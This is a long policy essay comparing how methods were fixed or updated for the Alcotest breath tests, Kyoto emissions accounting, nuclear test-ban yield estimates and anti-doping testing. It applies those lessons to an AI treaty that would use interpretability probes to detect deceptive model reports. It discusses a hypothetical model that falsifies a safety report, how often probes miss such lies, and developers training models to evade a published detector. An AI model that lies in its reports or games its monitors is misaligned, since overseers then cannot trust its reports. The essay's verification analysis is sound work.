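| Draeger had switched off a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error | Switch it back on | Nothing, because the court found no sign that the fault could produce a wrong result |

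The second problem shows how testing a device from the outside can miss an error. The Alcotest had done well on solutions of known strength, but the error occurred only when the first two samples disagreed and the driver gave a third. That produced six readings, and the programmer had reserved space for four. Suppose the IR and EC readings were 0.105 and 0.104 for the first sample, 0.082 and 0.079 for the second, and 0.083 and 0.081 for the third. The first sample is out of line with the others, so the result should be the lowest of the remaining four readings, 0.079, which the machine truncates to 0.07. But the machine could lose the second EC reading, the 0.079. It would then report 0.081 as 0.08, and the driver would be guilty. Draeger's programmer admitted the mistake and said he had not corrected it because the litigation was still going on.

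The wider tolerance range shows how much a method can change under the same name. Four readings of 0.095, 0.094, 0.082 and 0.081 average 0.088. Version 3.11 accepted them because all four are within 0.01 of the average, but they all fall outside the court's range of 0.083 to 0.093, which makes the result inadmissible. The State had doubled the range on its own initiative, and the court noted that this also hid the programming error, since fewer drivers had to give a third sample.

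To control later changes, the court required that only Draeger alter the firmware, that every printed result show the version number, and that the State describe proposed revisions in enough detail for lawyers to respond. A general announcement that the software had changed was not enough. Prosecutors had argued that they alone could choose a more accurate device, but the court said it would decide whether any new device was accurate enough to prove guilt. It declined the parties' request to appoint an independent software company to review future versions and left that question for the next challenge.

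Neither of the independent experts who evaluated the code noticed that the machine sometimes raised the EC reading by up to a quarter of its distance from the IR reading, to compensate for an ageing fuel cell. Draeger had advertised the two readings as completely independent, and the adjustment came to light only when Draeger's own programmer revealed it. The judges accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound.

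### Why New Jersey kept the uncorrected version

The court had ordered the corrections "forthwith". Draeger wrote a corrected version, 3.13, but five years later the machines were still running 3.11, and the State asked for permission to keep it. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2013), the State said version 3.13 would make its database of past test results unusable. The court had also ordered the State to build that database, in 2008, so that defendants could check how the machines performed.

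The court granted the request. It found that the State had not wilfully disobeyed and could not comply without damaging the database, and that version 3.11 was still reliable as long as courts used the worksheets. It added that women over 60 needed further protection. The drivers had argued that the machine was unfit for use without the ordered corrections. The judges could reject this partly because the error affected a calculation made after the machine had measured the breath. Each printout listed all the individual readings correctly, so anybody could redo the calculation by hand.

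There were practical reasons to avoid another long dispute. Claims Journal (2013) reported that more than 10,000 drink-driving cases had been on hold during the first one. Draeger had also told the State that it would stop servicing the machine after 2016, and the State was already looking for a replacement. Correcting software with only three years of support left may have seemed a poor use of money.

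The Cherry Hill Police Department's *New Standard Solution Report* (2026) records an Alcotest 7110 still in service in February 2026, nearly ten years after servicing was supposed to end. An officer tested it with a solution of known strength, 0.100%, and got six readings of 0.099% or 0.100%, so the device was still measuring accurately, at least in this routine check.

Version 3.11 also kept its small errors. Congress changed the dates of daylight saving time starting in 2007, but the version still follows the old calendar, so its clock is an hour off for several weeks each year. In its *Temporary Procedure for Evidential Breath Test Utilizing Alcotest 7110 MKIII-C Instruments* (2022), the New Jersey Division of Criminal Justice told police to enter the time of arrest an hour off the real time during one of these periods. It gave the same instruction for a period in March and April 2025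 in its *Temporary Procedure for Evidential Breath Test Utilizing Alcotest Instrument* (2025). The readings are unaffected, but a defence lawyer comparing the machine's record with the police report needs to know why the times differ.

### The missing thermometer

Version 3.11 was only part of the method the court had accepted. A technician also had to calibrate each machine against solutions of known strength, following a procedure that the State's forensic director, Thomas Brettell, had written in 2004. The regulations required calibration every six months but did not specify how.

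A simulator heats the solution to 34 °C, about the temperature of human breath, and the machine measures the vapour. A wrong temperature gives a wrong calibration, so under Brettell's procedure the technician checks the solution with a thermometer whose accuracy can be traced to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In 2016 prosecutors charged a State Police sergeant, Marc Dennis, with skipping this check and certifying that he had done it. He had calibrated machines in five counties, and the Attorney General's office counted 20,667 people who had given breath samples on those machines.

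In *State v. Eileen Cassidy*, Timpone (2018) applied the general acceptance test to the shortened procedure. The State argued that the machine had two temperature probes of its own, that no other state with the Alcotest required the extra thermometer, and that ten things would have to go wrong at once to produce an undetected error. Another retired judge, Joseph Lisa, had examined the evidence and found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Draeger made and calibrated both of the machine's own probes, and nobody knew how uncertain their readings were. The court agreed with Lisa and ruled the results inadmissible. It also vacated the conviction of Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty because of an Alcotest result and died before the ruling.

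The same court had let the State correct the programming error on a worksheet, but in that case the printouts preserved the readings that the software might lose. Nobody had written down the temperatures that Dennis was supposed to have checked, so there was no way to tell a good calibration from a bad one. The court recommended that technicians record the thermometer readings by hand from then on.

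Undoing the convictions took years. The State had waited about a year to notify the drivers, so the court relaxed the five-year limit for reopening their cases. In its *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2023), the New Jersey State Bar Association gave its own count of 27,426 affected tests and complained that many letters had never reached the people concerned. The Supreme Court was still settling disputes about the notices in 2024, when it considered the case of a driver with an earlier conviction from 2012 in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (Noriega, 2024).

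### A replacement that no court has examined

Draeger's newer machine, the Alcotest 9510, was meant to replace ageing equipment. When New Jersey approved it for police use, a police chief asked whether it complied with the 2008 ruling. According to the New Jersey Register's *50 N.J.R. 1818(c)* (2018), the State replied that the ruling applied to the 7110 and that its requirements were "not immediately applicable" to the new device. The court had also said in 2008 that it was not commenting on other models or their software.

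In 2023 the State asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to decide for all cases at once whether the new machine, the 9510, was reliable. In *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023), the court selected one of nine drivers who had challenged the machine, appointed Judge Richard Geiger to hold hearings, and suspended prosecutions that depended entirely on the 9510. Police could still pursue drivers on other evidence, such as their behavior, and results from the old machine were unaffected. In a June 2023 brief, the New Jersey State Bar Association took no position on whether the 9510 worked but asked for rigorous testing and an open process.

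The legal test had also changed. The court had abandoned Frye for criminal cases in February 2023, as the New Jersey State Bar Association (2023) notes in a brief for another case, so Geiger would have had to apply Daubert.

The hearings never took place, because the parties spent more than two years arguing about who would pay for the defence's experts. Cunningham's lawyers said she was the named party only by chance in a case that would affect drivers across the state. Geiger ordered the State to pay in August 2023. The State objected that paying would give it a say in which experts its opponent hired, and that Cunningham would have needed experts for her own challenge anyway. The Supreme Court sided with the State in October. The public defender's office found she did not qualify for help. In July 2025 the court ordered the State to pay for daily transcripts but again refused to make it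 pay for experts, and it rejected a final request in August.

Cunningham then withdrew her challenge. On 19 December 2025, the court dismissed the case and let all the suspended prosecutions go ahead (Blee, 2025, *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*). None of the other eight drivers had asked to take her place. The judges considered hiring their own experts or continuing without a defendant, but decided neither would work. After nearly 32 months, the court had made no finding on whether the 9510 is reliable, and drivers may still challenge it individually.

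The State still tells prosecutors to rely on the 2008 ruling, because the new machine does not change the courts' long acceptance of breath testing. This guidance was posted online by a New Jersey law firm (Kenneth Vercammen & Associates, *Attorney General memo to Prosecutions for DWI Alcotest 9510 machines*, 2026). A defender of linear probes would make the same argument from principle. The principle of breath testing is sound, but every problem that the 2008 court had to correct was in the implementation.

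Some of the old problems came back in the new machine. Ferketic (2024), in *Interim Guidance on DWI Prosecutions with Alcotest 9510 Instruments Pending Firmware Updates*, told police to ignore the average that the 9510 displayed as its final result and use the lowest reading, as New Jersey practice requires. Officers also had to check on a separate calculator that the readings agreed. Hilton (2025), in *Interim Guidance on Refusal Prosecutions with Alcotest 9510 Instruments*, wrote that the 9510 still required 1.5 litres of breath from women aged 60 and over, and that police should not charge them with refusal if they had blown at least 1.2 litres. The court had ordered the lower minimum for the old machine in 2008, but in 2025 the State was still waiting for another firmware update to apply it to the new one.

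Other parts of the ruling carried over better. *NJ Attorney General Memo to Prosecutors* (2026), another memo on the site of the law firm Kenneth Vercammen & Associates, lists 15 documents that prosecutors must give the defence in every 9510 case, including the certificates for the solutions and gases. The list is modelled on the 2008 one. The public database for the new machine did not exist yet, so drivers had to ask the prosecutor for their data.

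### Emissions accounting under the Kyoto Protocol

The drafters of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, knew that the methods for estimating emissions would change. Countries estimate their national emissions instead of measuring them directly. They multiply amounts of activity, such as tonnes of coal burned or numbers of cattle, by emission factors, which scientists revise as they learn more.

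Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol lets the parties revise a method without changing how existing commitments are judged. It adopts the methods for estimating emissions that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had accepted and the parties had agreed on in 1997. The parties must review these methods regularly and may revise them together, but a revised method applies only to commitments for periods adopted after the revision. The first targets, for 2008 to 2012, therefore kept the 1997 rules.

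The same article fixes the global warming potentials, the numbers that convert other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. In 1997 the figure for methane was 21, so a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC raised it to 23 in 2001 and 25 in 2007. The parties went on using 21 until the end of 2012 and adopted 25 for the second period, from 2013 to 2020.

Changing the conversion factor for methane in the middle of a period could have turned compliance into breach. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane in 1990, and has promised to cut its total to 92% of that level. If a tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, its 1990 total is 121 million tonnes and its limit is 111.3 million. If it now emits 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.25 million of methane, its total is 111.25 million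 and it just complies. If the factor changes to 25, the limit rises to 115 million but the current total rises to 116.25 million, so the country is in breach even though its emissions are the same. A government that had planned its policies around the old factor could fairly object.

In the meantime, expert reviewers checked each country's figures under the protocol. If a country had not followed the agreed methods and did not correct the problem, the reviewers could substitute their own estimate, which the rules required to err on the side that did not benefit the country. In 2008 the protocol's enforcement branch found that Greece's national system for estimating emissions fell short of the requirements and suspended Greece's right to trade emissions for some months. Greece could dispute whether it had followed the procedure, but the science behind the procedure was not at issue.

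The parties also improved the methods without formally revising them. In 2000 the IPCC published guidance on good practice, including how to estimate uncertainty. The parties agreed to treat it as an elaboration of the existing guidelines, so countries could use it for the first period. This worked because all the parties consented and because the guidance mostly told countries how to apply the old methods carefully. Whether new guidance counts as applying a method or changing it therefore depends partly on who is willing to agree.

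### Soviet test yields and the 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. Each side would monitor the other with its own instruments, but no text specified how to calculate a test's yield from its seismic signal, which was essential to checking the limit.

Seismologists estimate yield from the magnitude m of the waves, using a relation of the form

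m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons, b is typically about 0.75, and a depends on the rock under the test site. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, so they could fit a there. But the rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet explosion of the same yield therefore produces a larger signal, and an analyst who applies the Nevada value of a will overestimate it.

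The treaty's drafters had foreseen this difficulty, and a protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area to calibrate its formula. The exchange was to follow ratification, but the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime, and American analysts had to correct for the geology by indirect means.

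In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Two years earlier, seismologists outside the government, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey, had argued that the official estimates were too high because they did not allow enough for the difference in rock. In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency changed the official formula, which lowered estimates of Soviet yields by about 20%, *The New York Times* reported that April.

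With b at 0.75, adding only about 0.07 to a cuts the estimated yield by 20%, since 10^(0.07 ÷ 0.75) is roughly 1.25. That would lower the estimate for a test from 180 kilotons, which is 30 over the limit, to 144, which is legal. The uncertainty was larger than this correction. American officials said that a test they estimated at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

The administration changed the formula but did not withdraw its accusation. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* and concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. No tribunal heard the matter, so the Soviet Union had no formal way to make the administration apply the new formula to the old charges.

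The two governments eventually agreed on how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, using a cable beside the bomb to record how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. A new protocol, signed in 1990, gave each side the right to measure the other's tests this way if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, about a year before the Soviet Union dissolved.

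### Presumed validity and stored samples in sport

Anti-doping officials refer to whichever version of a method is current. The World Anti-Doping Code, which most international sports federations apply, presumes that a method is scientifically valid if the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has been peer reviewed. The Code does not list approved tests. WADA sets out the details for laboratories, such as how to report a result for the blood-boosting hormone EPO, in technical documents with the year in their names, and replaces them as the science changes.

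An athlete who wants to rebut the presumption must first notify WADA, which can then join the case. If the case reaches the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the arbitrators must appoint a scientific expert at WADA's request. Acceptance therefore shifts the burden of proof. A New York prosecutor must show that a DNA program is generally accepted, whereas a sports federation with an approved test can rely on the result without first proving that the test is valid.

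The Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu won such a challenge in 2013, before the Code contained this presumption. He had tested positive for human growth hormone. The test measures the ratio between different forms of the hormone in the blood, and a ratio above a fixed decision limit counts as doping. The arbitrators accepted the method as reliable but cleared him because the federation had not shown that the limit was reliable too. They were not satisfied with how the limit's designers had selected and modelled the data. WADA had the statistics redone and published revised limits in 2014. The presumption in the Code's next edition, in force from 2015, covered decision limits as well as methods.

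Approved methods can also be wrong in ways nobody has thought to test. Laboratories detect synthetic EPO partly by its size, because it is slightly heavier than the natural hormone. Around 2021 researchers reported a genetic variant, found mainly in people of East Asian descent, that makes the body produce a heavier form of natural EPO. WADA changed its technical document to make laboratories check for the variant. A rolling reference let it do this quickly, without a new Code or a judge's permission.

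Anti-doping organisations may store samples and retest them for up to ten years, using methods that did not exist when the samples were taken. The runner Rashid Ramzi lost his 2008 Olympic gold medal in the 1500 metres after a retest found CERA, a new form of EPO. Laboratories later learned to detect longer-lasting traces of certain anabolic steroids, and retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games led to sanctions against more than 100 athletes.

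This is less unfair than it may sound, because the method changes but the Code generally still judges athletes by the list of banned substances in force at the time. However, under the Code, WADA or the organisation that collected a stored sample can order further analysis of it, while an athlete who thinks a better method would clear him cannot.

### What the four cases show about correcting errors

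| Case | Fixed | Who could change it | Effect of a change on old results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcotest 7110 | Firmware version and calibration procedure | Draeger, with notice to the public; the court decided on admission | Courts recalculated or excluded them |
| Kyoto Protocol | Estimation methods and conversion figures | The parties together | None within the period |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, before 1990 | The limit, but no formula | Each government, for its own estimates | The accuser decided |
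| World Anti-Doping Code | The rule on what is banned, but not the test | WADA | New methods could convict on old samples |

Fixing a method version gave the most stability under the Kyoto Protocol. Governments could tolerate a known error for years because the same conversion figure applied to both the target and the emissions. But if breath-test software loses a driver's lowest reading, the error can only hurt the driver. Freezing a method therefore does less harm when its errors affect both sides of a comparison than when they all make a guilty finding more likely.

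Whether past results could be corrected depended more on the records kept than on the kind of reference. New Jersey could keep using flawed software because the printouts held the raw readings, and sports laboratories could retest samples up to ten years old because they had kept the urine and blood. Dennis had skipped the thermometer, so his results could not be corrected under any version of the procedure. American seismologists could re-estimate the yield of every Soviet test they had recorded, but they could not measure a Soviet explosion directly until 1988.

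The version name also didn't reliably identify what had been accepted. New Jersey's judges examined firmware 3.11 in great detail, but the larger failure came from a calibration step outside the software. Veerpalu won his case because of a threshold, although the arbitrators approved of the test itself. A legal text that fixed only the software would have missed both problems.

The heaviest burden fell on the people who had to challenge the method. The 2007 inquiry was good because twenty defendants, a bar association and a judge who could spend months on it pressed Draeger for its code. In *Cunningham* the State wanted a ruling that would bind every driver, but expected one driver to pay for the experts to test the machine. She gave up, and the machine stayed in use without the scrutiny its predecessor had received. Veerpalu at least had a forum in which the federation had to defend its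 numbers. The Soviet Union had no such forum when it was accused under a formula that only its accuser could revise.

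## Whether an AI treaty should freeze approved interpretability methods

As of late 2026, no AI treaty, draft treaty, regulation or technical standard appears to name an interpretability method as a way to prove a breach. Treaty drafters could therefore still choose among a fixed reference, a rolling reference, and a mixed design that fixes the test a method must pass but not the method.

### AI agreements and rules in late 2026

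*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the fullest draft treaties. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². To check how states use their AI chips, it lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, controls built into the chips, declarations of what the chips are running, and reruns to confirm those declarations. None of these involves examining a model's internals, because inspectors can count operations without knowing what the model represents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of agreements enforced through hardware, gives a similar list of chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls.

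Interpretability could still be used under Scher and colleagues' treaty later. The treaty's technical body may require "evaluations and other tests" of models that states trained with permission. The body also chooses and updates the test methods, so it could add a deception probe without a treaty amendment.

Among laws already in force, the EU AI Act probably comes closest. According to Mahale, who read the amended text in August 2026, it requires providers of high-risk systems to describe a system's general logic and to assess "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that Article 14 sets no accuracy threshold and names no method. They think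 a company could comply by using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to have mattered most.

Seth and Sankarapu also compiled an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. In the seven they examine most closely, including California's SB-53, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, the accepted evidence is behavioural testing, in some cases with documentation. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, so they could have missed a method named in an annex. But they also urge evaluators to start collecting evidence from probes and activation patching, which suggests that the rules don't already call for it.

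According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), lawmakers mostly had systems and decisions in mind when they wrote these duties. For an agent that works in many steps, a company is more likely to comply by reconstructing the inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. In our treaty case, the panel would then have only the logs, which cannot establish what the model knew.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as a largely unsolved problem for regulators, even when the model's weights are public. Our inspectors have an easier job, since they need to establish one fact about one statement.

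### Naming one version of a method

Freezing the approved methods lets every developer know in advance how inspectors will judge its models. It also stops inspectors from trying several methods and reporting only the one that finds a violation. If inspectors could choose among ten detectors that each wrongly flag 3% of honest mistakes, and the detectors' errors were independent, at least one detector would flag a given honest mistake 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Real detectors share some errors, so the true rate would be lower, but still well above the 3% that the inspectors would quote.

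If the treaty fixed the method, the panel would also not have to decide whether it is generally accepted, because states would have accepted it by ratifying the treaty. Ratification can bind states to a method without making it accurate. Governments could approve a method that most interpretability researchers reject, and the accused state would have little ground to complain.

The treaty would have to specify much more than the method's name, because analysts who agree on only the most influential setting still get different results more often than not. An annex for a deception probe would need to include the training examples, the software, the threshold and a rule for choosing the layer.

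A treaty annex that froze approved interpretability methods would soon be out of date. If it specified "layer 20", for example, that would be about halfway through Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, but only a quarter of the way through Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80. Some methods may also become impractical as models grow. Seth and Sankarapu want outside verifiers to work inside secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that keep the developer's weights secret. They think enclaves can already run probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full activation patching on models with more than 405 billion. A treaty that required patching could therefore leave inspectors unable to examine the largest models without seeing their weights.

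Publishing the exact detector also lets developers train models against it, which could make it less effective.

### Adopting whatever version is current

Scher and colleagues chose a rolling reference because AI changes quickly and research on verification is still young. Under their draft, the technical body updates its verification methods, but any member of an executive council, initially the United States and China, can veto an update. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may immediately change some limits, such as the cap on training, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This power does not cover verification methods.

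Applied to interpretability, this design would have let the treaty body drop sparse autoencoders when researchers did. But it could also let the body change the rules after a developer has acted. Suppose a developer deploys a model when the approved probe's threshold is 0.70, and the model's false report scores 0.62. A year later the body lowers the threshold to 0.60, and inspectors reopen the case. The ban on knowing falsification has not changed, but the developer has now broken it. Even a careful developer who ran the approved probe before deployment could not have foreseen this.

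The design also gives a lot of power to whoever updates the list. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could veto a method that might show one of its own companies had broken the treaty, while a developer in Brazil would be bound by whatever the two had agreed on. Other states may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. The veto also applies to removals, so one council member could keep a discredited method on the list.

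### Fixing the test and leaving the method open

In a mixed design, the treaty fixes what inspectors must prove, the cases with known answers on which they must test their method, the maximum error rates, and the evidence the parties must preserve. Inspectors may then use any method that passes.

Seth and Sankarapu have worked out much of such a design, as a voluntary pilot for checking developers' safety claims:

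- The developer makes a claim that the verifier can test on examples the developer doesn't control, for instance that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons.
- The developer supports it with a linear probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.
- Before the evaluation, the verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe.
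- The verifier reproduces the results in a secure enclave, within a fixed computing budget, and publishes the outcome even if the reproduction fails.

The pilot still fixes the three types of evidence, so it is less flexible than a fully mixed design would be. Its standard for probes is also too weak to support a finding of breach. The *AgentDecept* probe would pass, although it missed most deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate. A treaty should instead set a maximum false positive rate on honest mistakes and a minimum detection rate, both at the threshold that inspectors will use.

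The choice of test cases matters even more than the choice of score. Natarajan and colleagues' standard deception probe was nearly perfect on one dataset and worse than guessing on another, so it could pass or fail depending on who chose the examples. The main weakness of the mixed design is that the people who choose the test cases in effect decide what counts as a lie. They would have to decide, for example, whether a model that forgot the early trials and did not check its logs made an honest mistake. The test cases will also become outdated as models begin to mislead in ways the test writers did not foresee.

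Mahale suggests instead fixing the share of analyses that must agree. A company would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, run all the combinations, and publish the share that support its claim. A regulator would not have to decide which settings are right. But the company draws up the list, so it could leave out settings that give unwelcome results. Still, adding this rule to an error-rate test would help a panel see how much a finding depends on the inspectors' choices.

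The treaty should require the developer to keep the exact weights of the deployed model, the full text of the disputed run and the software needed to replay it, so that a later panel can try a better method. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the technical body request copies of some models during and after training, but those copies might differ from the model the developer eventually deployed.

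A panel also needs to check that the preserved evidence bears on the finding. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. Some reports could draw on evidence from inside a second model, such as labels from sparse autoencoders. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped in the internal evidence from a different passage. The reports cited this wrong evidence 9.65 times each on average, almost as often as they cited the right evidence (10.13). Reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports as largely correct but seriously misusing evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

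The reports could be right because the auditor had also read the passage. A panel could make the same mistake if it concluded from the logs that the report was false and then cited activations that proved nothing. Human judges may do better than a small language model, but a treaty could test this by requiring inspectors to also give their analysts the activations from an unrelated run, without saying which was which. If the analysts reported a lie in both sets, the panel should disregard their reading.

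### Expiry dates and update bodies

An expiry date limits how long a treaty can rely on a method that has gone out of favour. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years and say that the interval may need to be shorter. It would probably need to be shorter for interpretability, since sparse autoencoders gained and lost favour within about two years.

A short expiry period also creates a problem. If a method's approval lapses before anything has replaced it, inspectors cannot prove that a model knew its report was false, and a state that expects an accusation has an incentive to delay the replacement. An approval could instead cover only models on which somebody has measured the method's error rates. It would then lapse when a developer released a new model, and inspectors could renew it by measuring the error rates on that model. They would have to do this early, ideally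 when the developer first declares the model, because under Scher and colleagues' draft an accused state has only five days to answer a complaint.

States can protect their interests by approving methods themselves, but diplomats know little about false positive rates. Scientists can judge the tests, although many of the best qualified work for the developers. Seth and Sankarapu propose relying on existing evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, but acknowledge that these are largely American and British. A Chinese developer could reasonably object to a list of approved methods drawn up entirely by those evaluators.

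Lan and colleagues prefer their public platform to an official body, which could be corrupted or give opaque reasons for its standards. They also argue that keeping guidelines open to revision avoids locking in assumptions too early. A treaty body could use such a platform as a source of criticism, but to decide a case it would need a version of the rules fixed as of a specific date.

A treaty could make it harder to add a method than to suspend one. An independent scientific panel would confirm that a new method had passed the test, and the council could then approve it. The panel could suspend a method without the council if new evidence put its error rate above the limit. A mistaken suspension might let a guilty developer escape for a while, but leaving a bad method on the list could lead to false findings against several states.

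### Whether a later method may convict or only clear

Courts often allow new techniques on old evidence, as in the 1976 and 1980 murder cases that investigators reopened with DNA. The argument for doing the same with AI is that a developer whose model evades today's detector should not be safe from later findings once the model is deployed. If later methods could be used only to clear developers, the evidence that developers had to preserve would help only the accused.

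The argument against retesting reports with new methods is that it eventually wrongly accuses innocent developers. If inspectors retested an honest report with one new method a year for ten years, and each method had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 9.6%. But letting accused states retest as often as they liked would help guilty states clear themselves. A guilty state that tried five independent methods, each of which detects 80% of lies, would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that missed the lie.

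Clearing somebody also requires a different kind of accuracy. A method that convicts must rarely flag honest mistakes, while one that clears must rarely miss lies. Suppose a panel initially thinks a lie and a mistake are equally likely:

| Method | Probability of a lie if the method flags the statement | Probability of a lie if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 18.9% of lies, flags 1% of mistakes | 95% | 45% |
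| Catches 94% of lies, flags 3% of mistakes | 97% | 6% |

These are the rates of the *AgentDecept* probe and of one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, though neither team measured them on honest mistakes about test results. At those rates, a positive result from the first method could help to convict a state, but a negative result would be almost no evidence of innocence. A treaty that let "any later approved method" clear a state would therefore be too lenient unless it also required a minimum detection rate.

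A sensible rule would give each side one retest, with the method and threshold named in advance. A later method that met the detection requirement could clear an accused state. A later method that flagged the report could reopen the investigation. The panel would still need other evidence before it found a breach, such as training documents showing that clean reports were rewarded regardless of the results. Some guilty developers would escape, particularly those who kept few documents.

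### A treaty signed in early 2024

Suppose the states in our case had signed their treaty in early 2024 and approved an analysis based on sparse autoencoders. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers extended the method to models with billions of parameters in mid-2024, so the states would have approved it before it had worked at that scale. The annex would also have described a design that researchers soon replaced.

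In 2025, leading researchers downgraded the method. In February 2026 a developer deploys the model that made the false safety report, and in June another state alleges a breach. Inspectors train an autoencoder on the model and also fit a linear probe. The two methods disagree, and the result depends on which one the treaty recognises:

| Treaty design | Autoencoder flags a lie, probe does not | Probe flags a lie, autoencoder does not |
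|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, no expiry | Breach | No breach |
| Fixed reference that expires after 18 months | Knowledge not proven | Knowledge not proven |
| Rolling reference, probe replaces autoencoder in late 2025 | No breach | Breach |
| Rolling reference, probe replaces autoencoder in May 2026 | No breach | Breach, by a method approved after deployment |
| Rolling reference, a council member vetoes the change | Breach | No breach |
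| Mixed design | Breach only if the autoencoder passes the test on this model | Breach only if the probe passes the test on this model |

Under a fixed reference with no expiry date, the accused state could show that the inspectors had misapplied the annex, but not that the annex was wrong. It could lose even if it quoted Google DeepMind's researchers at length in its defense. An expiry date avoids this problem, but once it passes, the inspectors have nothing to use if the model really did lie.

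The rolling reference gives three different results for the same model and the same report, depending on when the council acted and whether anyone used a veto. An accused state on the council could check which method was likely to favour it before voting. A cautious technical body might also have removed the autoencoder in 2025 without approving a replacement, since specialists still considered deception probes unreliable in September 2026.

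Under the mixed design, the inspectors would test both methods on several hundred honest mistakes by the accused model and on lies with known answers. They would judge each method only on these results, so an autoencoder could pass even though researchers had downgraded it. Nobody has published such a test, but some probes have misclassified role-play or obedience as lying, which suggests that many would fail. If the methods failed, the panel could find that the report was false but not that the model knew it was. If both methods passed but disagreed, a panel that gave the accused the benefit of the doubt would find no breach.

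The mixed design would also have had problems in 2024. Its drafters would have needed a definition of a knowing falsehood at least two years before Hollinsworth and colleagues published theirs. Their test cases would probably have been short chats, whereas the model in this case works through a long series of trials. The treaty would have had to let the scientific panel add cases, with notice to the parties before the new cases applied.

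### Which design each position favours

Sceptics who think no method is settled enough would keep interpretability off the list of accepted proof and let inspectors use it only for leads. If a treaty had to admit some method, they would probably choose the mixed design with strict error limits, because that design admits no method until it has passed. A fixed reference would worry them most, since it could lock in a mistake. They should change their minds if independent teams found that one unchanged procedure met the same error limits on three successive generations of models, and that different analysts using it reached the same verdict on nearly every statement.

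Defenders of the older methods would want the treaty to name linear probing and let a technical body update the layers, training examples and thresholds. The principle would stay fixed while the implementation changed, much as California courts accepted DNA typing and then admitted each new kit. Their case would weaken if reasonable probes often classified the same statement in opposite ways, or if the method kept needing a new fix for each model. There is already some evidence of the second problem, since the "Did you lie?" probe did worse than guessing on one of the tests of Gemma 4.

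Supporters of measured accuracy would choose the mixed design because it judges a method by its error rates rather than by its acceptance. A gap between test cases and real cases would weaken their position more than anyone else's. If a probe flagged 1% of staged mistakes but 10% of those that models made in ordinary use, a treaty limit based on staged cases would be misleading. They might then prefer a rolling list run by specialists who could spot the problem, or agree with the sceptics that inspectors should use interpretability only for leads. Inspectors could look for such a gap by running the approved method on ordinary errors from deployed models, using only errors where the developer's records show that the model never had the right information.
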